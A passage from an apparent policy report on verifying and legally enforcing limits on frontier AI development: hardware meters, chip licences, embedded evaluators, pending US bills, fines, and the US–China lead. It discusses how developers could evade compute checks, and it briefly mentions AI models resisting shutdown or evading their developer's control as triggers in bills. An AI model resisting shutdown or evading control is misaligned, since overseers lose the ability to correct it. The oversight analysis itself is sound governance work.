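A stronger design would store hashes of the traffic, so that an inspector who re-ran a declared job could check that it produced the same messages the original chips had sent. Inventing a record afterwards would be harder, because the false job would have to match traffic recorded at the time. A tap can't detect work that stays inside one chip or traffic on cables the inspector doesn't know about. Recording unencrypted messages could expose customers' conversations or parts of a model, whereas hashes alone reveal very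 little.

Network operators already use taps for security and fault-finding, but using them to verify AI training is still a proposal. Scher and Thiergart expect that software would struggle to recognise disguised work from outside signals such as power use. They think it might succeed if inspectors could briefly see the site's code, because inspectors could then train the software on correctly labelled examples from the same chips.

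### Small groups with slow outside links

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare checks made after the fact to a tax audit, and preventive controls to payroll tax, which the employer withholds before paying the worker. They think a pause needs both, because controls without audits encourage covert evasion.

Scher and Thiergart's preferred example of advance control is dividing a data centre into small groups of chips. The chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside the group. They could serve a chatbot, since text contains little data, but could not easily join a larger training run.

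A limit on how much data a group of chips may send can leave enough capacity for generating text while making ordinary training across groups impractical. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes per second. Generating 100,000 tokens a second would use less than a tenth of that, at about four bytes per token. Training a model of 100 billion parameters requires exchanging adjustments to all of them, which is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. One exchange would take more than five and a half hours, whereas ordinary training makes one every few seconds.

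Training methods that communicate less make the limit less effective. For a 10-billion-parameter model, an exchange would take 33 minutes, which fits within INTELLECT-1's 38-minute interval between exchanges. Compression could shorten it further. Ansari discusses another proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment. It would restrict chips to less than one gigabyte per second when communicating outside an approved group. At close to that speed, even the larger model's exchange would take just over three minutes. He found no quantitative analysis of which limits would stop frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing.

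The limit also doesn't restrict work inside a group. In 23 days at the usual speed, 128 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP, the most MIRI's draft agreement allows for further training of an existing model.

Checking that links are slow exposes very little, because the inspector needs to see the cables and switches but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. Ansari agrees that limits on external equipment are a near-term option, but calls limits built into the chips speculative. Slowing links at the data-centre level could be one of the quickest ways to let people keep using chatbots while large training runs are paused.

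### Licences and sealed modules

A licensed chip works only while it has a valid digital permit. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits across the chip each control an essential function. Each permit adds to an allowance that the chip uses up as it computes. When it runs out, the circuits stop the chip from working properly. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100.

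An allowance of this kind could enforce a compute cap, but it wouldn't create a weekly rest day, because the owner could use it at any time. To create a rest day, the authority would have to issue daily permits and leave out every seventh day. Permits also can't distinguish allowed from forbidden work, and the authority learns little beyond which chips have requested them. Several governments could share control of the permits, although nobody has built such a system or settled what should happen if one government fails to respond.

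Some of the components exist. H100 chips already count their operations and can prove which firmware they are running, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But the counters are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them too easy to manipulate to catch a determined cheat. He says both on-chip metering and licensed shutdown need research, and cites another review that found no working prototype of on-chip metering.

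A tamper-resistant module would put the controls beside the chip instead. The best-known design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), places a small secure processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip. The processor could count operations, limit which other chips the AI chip can contact, or compare the chip's memory with the declared job. If someone opened the enclosure, the module would erase its secret data or permanently disable the chip.

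FlexHEG could prove facts about a training run, including that certain operations did not happen, without giving the inspector the underlying data. But if one secure processor controls everything, anyone who breaks its security can get around every rule. Its effect on the chip's speed is also unknown, because all data has to pass through it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious and cites the designers' view that strong physical security could take several years.

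Nvidia already offers a more limited version of the idea, a protected mode called confidential computing. It isolates a program even from the machine's owner and proves to an outsider which program is running. An inspector could use it to confirm that the model she tests is the one a company deploys. When Ansari wrote, the technology didn't support work spread over several graphics processors, so inspectors couldn't use it to verify a frontier training run. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into similar protected areas on ordinary processors.

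Ansari therefore thinks governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break. Nuclear inspectors work on a similar principle. The lower standard is reasonable when a violation takes months, as a large training run does, and inspectors return often enough to find a broken seal before the violation ends.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see plans, internal discussions and test results that a meter can't show. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by mid-October the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because information about compute and training is commercially sensitive and other details could help malicious users. Evaluators can instead examine the material and publish their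 conclusions.

Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

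These exclusions would limit how the evaluators could enforce a pacing rule. To check a compute cap without knowing a model's architecture, they would have to calculate the total from chips and hours instead of multiplying the number of parameters by the amount of training data. They would also have to use invoices and usage totals, rather than customer data, to tell whether work counted towards a customer floor.

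Giving inspectors access to evidence also doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving was a separate project, as McCandlish explains in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, but Anthropic's redactions are an example of the problem. They covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, thezvi notes, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by receiving the full report in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

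Other reviewers have had fewer rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of the company's August report. The reviewers worked only from an internal version of it, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Under Anthropic's new three-tier system, evaluators in the lowest tier still need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, is in that tier.

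Outside review can still change what a company tells the public. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) released an updated assessment that anticipated changes to the published version. But thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a written risk report that a company could not easily game. This doubt is a good reason to let evaluators compare the report with internal records and talk to the people who did the work.

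Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. However, a Reuters report carried by NDTV cites experts who worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A government could remove that incentive by assigning evaluators itself.

Another concern is that there may be too few inspectors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 works out to the equivalent of 200,000 H100s per researcher. The six could investigate a suspicious project closely, but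 they would need automated records to check a rule that covered every job.

Evaluators who hold a company's secrets also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. An inspectorate with records from every AI company would be a more attractive target.

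### Auditors and whistleblowers

Auditors can compare records that different people keep for different reasons. A company that hides 5,000 chips from an AI regulator must still explain the purchase to its accountants and the electricity use to its supplier. Comparing records works best when they come from outside the company, and it reveals little about what the chips computed.

Whistleblowers can describe intentions as well as machines. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, and note that they have strong precedent. A secret training run needs people to prepare the data, keep the chips working and fix errors. If 50 people knew about it, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is:

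1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

In practice, colleagues influence one another, and people in some countries risk prison for talking to foreign inspectors. If AI systems did so much of the work that only five people knew about the run, the chance that any of them would report it would fall to about 10%. Whistleblowing could therefore become less reliable as recursive self-improvement gets closer, and governments would depend more on the technical methods that are not ready yet.

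### Why a waiting period is harder to check than a shutdown

Because a shutdown is a physical state, inspectors can check it by counting the chips, sealing the breakers and reading the electricity meter. They can do this without learning anything about the company's research or trusting anyone's account of what the machines were for.

Compliance with a waiting period depends on what people use the model for. One copy of a new model may be checking monitoring software, which the rule allows, while another checks training software, which it forbids. Both draw the same power and send similar traffic. Inspectors can use compute accounting to show that both jobs took place and re-run them to confirm the results, but neither method establishes whether the second job broke the rule.

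The inspector therefore has to read the instructions people gave the model, and perhaps see what they did with its answers. If one in every 1,000 internal jobs broke the rule, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The inspector would still have to recognise it, and an employee who knew the rule could describe the job as safety work. The sample would also expose much of the company's current research, including projects unrelated to the violation.

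Some parts of a waiting period are easier to check. Inspectors can use saved copies with recorded hashes to establish when a developer finished a model, and access logs to see who used it. They would need little more than these records to check compliance with a ban on all internal use during the wait, but such a ban would also stop the safety research and testing that the wait is meant to allow.

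The table matches each rule to the evidence it needs. The last column assumes that inspectors can enter the site.

| Rule | Main evidence | What could escape notice | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle period for all work | Chip count, sealed breakers, power and cooling readings | A few chips within the meter's margin; undeclared sites | Possible now |
| Idle period for training only | Job records, re-run samples, slow links between groups of chips | Small training jobs among customer requests | Slow links are near-term; re-running needs research |
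| Waiting period | Completion date, log of every use, instructions to the model, staff interviews | Capability research described as safety work | Depends on employee-level access, which is voluntary |
| Throttling | Timed test programs, proof of the chip's settings | Speed restored between tests; extra chips | Possible now for permanently slowed chips; circuits that slow chips on command exist only in simulation |
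| Cap on training computation | Chip-hours matched to declared jobs, re-run samples | Runs small enough to fit in the unexplained hours | Records exist; methods that resist cheating need research |
| Cap on cluster size | Chip count, inspection of cables and switches | Small clusters that train together over long distances | Possible now at declared sites |
| Allocation floor | Chip-hours by use, customers' invoices, published safety research | Research disguised as customer service | Records exist, but auditors need inside access |
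| Perplexity limit | Secret test text, run on the model as it was after pretraining | Gains from later training and longer reasoning | Possible now if developers provide the model |

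## Legal powers and comparison with existing compute rules

An inspector can do little about a violation unless a law contains the rule and gives someone the power to enforce it. Neither the US nor the European Union yet requires AI developers to leave chips idle, wait before using a new model or limit the size of a training run. Their compute laws mostly set thresholds above which a developer must report, test or publish something but may continue training. Export controls do restrict computing power, but by limiting who may buy chips.

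### What the threshold laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may contest that presumption. Otherwise it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also order the developer to withdraw a model from the European market, though the developer could still keep training its next one.

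California's SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

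New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test. It allows 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315 also uses the 10^26 threshold. California may soon add independent oversight of AI companies, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a law on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

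Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models if they count compute differently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that estimates of training compute usually include only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^24 to generate training data, the EU total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A law with the same threshold that counted only pretraining would not cover the model.

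The article recommends thresholds as a filter for finding models that deserve closer study. Crossing the threshold is expensive, so universities and small companies stay below it. Like caps, thresholds miss small dangerous models and become less effective as methods improve, but setting one wrongly does less harm. If a legislature sets a threshold too low, harmless developers have to do some extra paperwork and testing, whereas a cap set too low ends their research.

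Compute rules can also be short-lived or fail to become law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office. California's legislature passed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

A compute threshold can restrict deployment without restricting training. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill that would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in federal testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Such a rule could delay a release by months, but the developer could still use the finished model internally, where it would contribute most to self-improvement.

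### Export controls and the cap on countries

US export controls require a government licence to send advanced chips to certain countries, which has led Nvidia to make less powerful chips for China. The controls do not limit how much training an American company may do in the US.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office, is the closest the US has come to a compute cap. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* describes a draft from the previous month, with different figures from the final rule. The draft divided countries into three groups. The US and its close allies faced no strict limits. China, Russia and some others remained barred from the most advanced chips. Every other country had a cap on the total computing power it could import, equivalent to about 32,000 H100s in 2025.

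A cap on chips does not limit how long a training run can last. At the speed assumed for the illustrative run, 32,000 chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The draft therefore limited how quickly a country could train a frontier model but did not forbid training one.

Companies that met strict security standards could build larger clusters in the capped countries, up to the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by early 2027. Officials chose these sizes to stay about a year behind the largest clusters they expected anyone to build. This fixed lag was similar to the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for models, but it applied to countries and did not limit how fast developers in the US could go.

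The draft also limited where companies could place their chips. A company from the US or an allied country that joined the programme could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside that group, and at most 10% in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half in the US. These shares are much easier to check than an allocation floor, because an auditor could count the chips at each site without knowing what they are computing.

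Another provision required a licence to export the parameters of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had made those parameters public. That threshold would rise automatically as freely downloadable models improved, because controlling a model has little value when a better one is available to everyone. A cap meant to slow development would instead have to fall as methods improved.

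Chip companies objected that the rule would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Transformer doubted this, since Chinese chips were worse and scarce, but called the complaints about compliance costs fair. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies, and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. An agency had created a worldwide system of compute caps without a new act of Congress, and the next administration abandoned it within four months, also without one.

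### Who could order a slowdown today

The US government has already made an AI company suspend its models without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Representative Ted Lieu said the Commerce Department had acted because of the models' hacking abilities and had awkwardly resorted to an export law, according to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner.

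This use of export law is a poor precedent for pacing. Export law exists to control what reaches foreigners, so it gives the department no obvious authority over how long a company trains a model in its own American data centre. Suspending a model also frees the chips that ran it, which the developer can then use for research unless the order forbids that too.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence, is another possible legal basis. Biden's executive order relied on it to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. The Act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities. A president might stretch this power to reserve part of a company's chips for defensive cybersecurity, which would work like an allocation floor. An order to leave the same chips idle would be harder to defend in court, because idle chips supply nothing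 to the armed forces.

Other powers are narrower still. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February, but a government can't make a company stop training models by refusing to buy from it. Texas can cut power to data centres to protect the grid, regardless of what their chips are used for. All of these powers also depend on a president willing to use them, and Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces".

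### The texts before Congress

Several bills would create more specific powers, but any that haven't passed by January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House, but Trump will still be president.

| Text | Sponsors | Trigger | Penalty | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | An incident such as an AI resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | In a House committee |
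| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Developing advanced AI before federal rules exist, or superintelligence at any time | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | Unveiled in September; long odds |
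| Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 | Sanders, with Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | No fine specified | In a Senate committee since March |
| Anthropic's draft | None | Imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring over 50 people | A court could suspend the model | Private draft |

#### Lieu's shutdown bill

Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is the closest of these to throttling. It would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider gradual measures, including slowing inference and changing the compute allocated to a model. The secretary could also order proportionate action after an incident. The bill gives no clear power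 to stop a company from training the model's successor.

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed in the earlier examples. At $1, it would buy twice as much, so the threshold measured in FLOP rises as computing gets cheaper. The bill requires the secretary to update the definition annually. Without those updates, increasingly capable models would fall outside it each year.

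The operator must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These conditions would exclude unreleased systems, where self-improvement is most likely to begin. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI hadn't released, and that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that drew attention to it.

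The draft bill is dated 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed its models' role in that breach. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the breach, but the date makes this unconvincing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He expects companies to treat the government's requirements as a safe minimum and stop competing to exceed them. He also doubts that officials could use the power in time to stop a cyberattack.

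The bill's timetable supports that doubt. The secretary could issue an order quickly, but the government might learn that it needed one only after the damage was done, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The order would apply while the company appealed. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could then go to a federal appeals court.

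#### Emergency orders and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict development as well as deployment, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The power would therefore cover training. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that a developer could demand a fast hearing at which the department would have to justify its order, and that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill passed, the government could no longer use export law for that purpose.

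Both this power and the one in Lieu's bill are for emergencies, whereas pacing is meant to begin before anyone can identify an imminent disaster. A company that shortened its research cycle from 120 days to 60 might pose no imminent risk on any particular day, so a regulator who waited for one would not intervene until the end of the acceleration.

Anthropic's draft bill is more restrictive about who may intervene. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, even after finding an imminent danger. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal body could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would have 72 hours to report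 a danger to the department.

The draft puts a framework that Anthropic published in June into legislative language. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework's rules apply only to developers of very large models, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no products, which Lieu's revenue test would miss.

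Critics think Anthropic was protecting itself with its leaked draft bill. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the company seems more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in the post, calls the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He says weakening these powers might make sense for someone who didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic has particular reason not to, after the Pentagon's ban and the June suspension.

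Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from a vindictive official, but it delays action when a model is already causing harm. The delay would matter much less for a pacing rule, because a cap or waiting period runs for months and a court could hear a dispute before the developer had gained much from a violation.

The draft would also override some state laws, as would the FRONTIER Act in its original form. Trahan proposed in November to keep stronger state laws and override only weaker ones. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to clarify that states would keep a role in regulating evaluators and companies' ability to shut models down. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement. Overriding state laws affects pacing directly, because California could otherwise impose a waiting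 period on the many AI companies based there even if Congress did not.

Amodei's November outline proposes much more than the October draft, including risk assessments before training and the 60- to 90-day wait. Bullock, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), wants someone to turn the outline into a bill so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects in the same article that the proposed waits are too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Two AI Futures Project researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, fear that reviewing models one by one would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval, because nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers.

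#### The two Sanders bills

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes furthest. According to its official summary, it would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives no compute figure. The permanent ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people would argue that today's best models already qualify, so the agency might have to begin by deciding whether products on sale were illegal.

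The earlier data-centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would restrict the supply of computing power by stopping the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and those above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. A site for the illustrative 20,000 chips would exceed 20 megawatts. Existing sites could run at full speed indefinitely, so the bill would roughly cap each company's fleet at its present size.

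After one year of the freeze, a company whose computing power had been growing fourfold a year would have a quarter of what it had planned. It would still benefit from better methods. It might also look for capacity abroad, so the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

Even if AI became safe, the moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws that dealt with job losses, shared the industry's wealth, let local communities veto data centres and kept those centres from raising electricity bills. Congress would also have to pass a law expressly ending the moratorium. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and refuse future permits to violators, but the bill sets no fine for building despite the ban.

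### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

AI companies might try to slow development without waiting for Congress, but an agreement between rivals to do so could break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and each company would escape the pressure to match the other. American courts generally treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose.

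Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that break antitrust law risk criminal fines of up to $100 million and lawsuits for triple damages, and their executives risk up to ten years in prison.

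The antitrust risk depends on the form of cooperation. A company may delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and rivals may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. They can probably also share methods for testing models if each decides for itself what to do with the results. A shared perplexity limit is much closer to an agreement on output. Altman and Brockman's plan relies on such a limit, so it would be among the proposals most exposed to this risk.

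The simplest way to avoid antitrust problems is a statute that imposes the slowdown, since companies would then be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt a narrow agreement. One model is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that join a voluntary agreement under government supervision a defence against antitrust claims. The government approved such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. Before joining a pacing agreement, companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would prosecute, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

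The commitments the US government has sponsored so far are all voluntary. In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In late September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. These commitments might produce records that a pacing rule could later use, but none of them limits how fast a company develops AI.

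### What a penalty would have to outweigh

A developer that considers only money will obey a rule if the expected fine exceeds the profit from breaking it:

fine needed = value of the lead ÷ chance of being caught

Suppose a company ignores a 60-day waiting period. In the earlier example, where research with the older model goes two thirds as fast, this gains it 20 days. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, the company would take in about $32.6 billion a year. Suppose the 20-day lead wins enough customers to raise its profits by 5% of that revenue, or $1.63 billion. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching the violation, the fine must exceed $3.26 billion to deter the company, or about $54 million for each day of the wait.

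None of the bills contains this waiting period, but their daily rates give an idea of what lawmakers consider a severe penalty.

| Rate of fine | Total for 60 days | Share of the fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million a day (Lieu's bill, ordinary violation) | $120 million | 4% |
| $10 million a day (FRONTIER Act, one violation) | $600 million | 18% |
| $20 million a day (Lieu's bill, defying an order) | $1.2 billion | 37% |
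| 3% of annual turnover (EU maximum) | $0.98 billion | 30% |

The 5% is an assumption. If the lead were worth 1% of revenue, the fine would need to exceed $652 million, and the two largest penalties in the table would be enough. The lead could also be worth far more. Bullock describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar company, and a lead that raised its value by 1% would be worth $10 billion. None of these fines would deter a company that expected the winner of the race to dominate the economy.

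Better inspection reduces the fine a government needs. In the example, $1.8 billion would be enough if the chance of detection were 90%. Fines based on turnover also rise as a company grows, whereas a fixed daily fine matters less to it each year.

A penalty that takes away the lead would be easier to set, because nobody has to put a price on the lead. A regulator could bar the offender from using its new model for research for an extra period. With a 50% chance of detection, a company that stood to gain 20 days would need to lose 40 if caught. The regulator could also make the company delete an illegally built model. The Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Deletion would have to cover any later models built using the illegal one, and identifying them would be as hard as policing the waiting period itself.

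Sanders and Casar rely on harsher threats. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their "corporate death penalty" would dissolve a company and cancel its charter. Prosecutors might hesitate to use it if hospitals and the government depended on the company's models, and a developer might count on that hesitation. The threat of prison is more credible because it falls on particular people. An engineer who would gain little from the company's lead over its rivals has a strong reason to refuse an illegal order if obeying it could mean years in prison.

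### The proposals beside existing law

The table sets the five kinds of pacing rule beside the two kinds of compute rule already in force.

| Rule | What it limits | How officials would measure it | Legal status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle periods | Time in which chips may work | Chip counts, sealed breakers, power readings | No AI law; Texas can cut data centres' grid power in emergencies | Extra chips make up the lost time |
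| Waiting periods | Use of a new model to develop others | Completion dates, usage logs, staff interviews | Outlined by Amodei; Anthropic follows a 14-day version voluntarily | Capability research can pass for safety research |
| Throttling | Speed of chips or AI services | Timed tests, proof of a chip's settings | Lieu's bill would make officials consider it for AI services | Extra chips restore total output |
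| Compute caps | Total computation or number of chips | Chip-hours matched to declared jobs | Draft treaties only; the US withdrew its caps on countries | Better methods need less computation |
| Allocation floors | Share of compute left for capability research | Chip-hours by use, customers' invoices | Proposal only | Research can pass for customer service, and the permitted share grows with the fleet |
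| Compute thresholds | Nothing directly; crossing one triggers duties | Total training computation | In force in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027 | Training continues |
| Export controls | Who may obtain advanced chips | Licences, sales and customs records | In force in the US | No limit on developers at home |

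## What happens when some developers are not bound

Fines and prison terms deter only the developers that a government can punish. Anthropic's voluntary delay doesn't bind its American rivals, and a US law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Opponents can therefore object to any rule that slows AI on the grounds that developers who obey it will fall behind the others.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A federal law would solve the problem among US companies by slowing them all, but it would not bind developers abroad, which in practice means China.

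The argument that a US slowdown would hand the lead to China has four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake the US while it slows down.
2. They would keep advancing at their present speed.
3. Losing the lead would do more harm than the slowdown prevents.
4. The US could neither speed up again in time nor persuade China to slow down too.

### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the main estimates of how far Chinese models trail the US frontier. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. This probably understates the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for this.

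| Source | Estimated US lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 7 months | Public release dates |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months; about a year for China to catch up if the US halted | The group's judgement |
| IFP | About 13 months from compute alone, of which copying recovers 6.5 | A 16-fold advantage in compute; experiments with distillation |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | His own statement |

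The gap can look smaller on a single benchmark. Freedom Bunker notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early November, ranks just behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

IFP's figure is the only one in the table calculated from a cause, the US advantage in compute. Leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and IFP converts that ratio into time using the past relation between compute and capability. The ratio may grow. According to The Decoder, a policy paper by Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling and distillation, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures.

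IFP's numbers also give a rough price for limiting compute at home. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of US compute costs 13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months of lead. ChinaTalk makes the same point in general terms: because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, US companies could give up a big share of theirs and lose less ground than people expect. But the AI Futures Project's example floors would cut research compute about tenfold for a company that had spent half its fleet on capabilities. That would cost:

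13 × ln(10) ÷ ln(16) ≈ 10.8 months

The lead would shrink to only about two months, even if Chinese developers copied nothing. On these figures, mild limits on compute look tolerable but severe ones do not.

### Whether followers slow down when the leader does

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. These developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that US companies have already proven, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price. Some also benefit from theft. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this help.

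The AI Futures Project relies on the same argument when it calls domestic pacing worthwhile even if China doesn't reciprocate. Its two figures, a lag of four to eight months and a year to catch up with a stationary leader, imply that it expects the follower to slow to between a third and two thirds of its earlier speed.

The time a lead lasts is:

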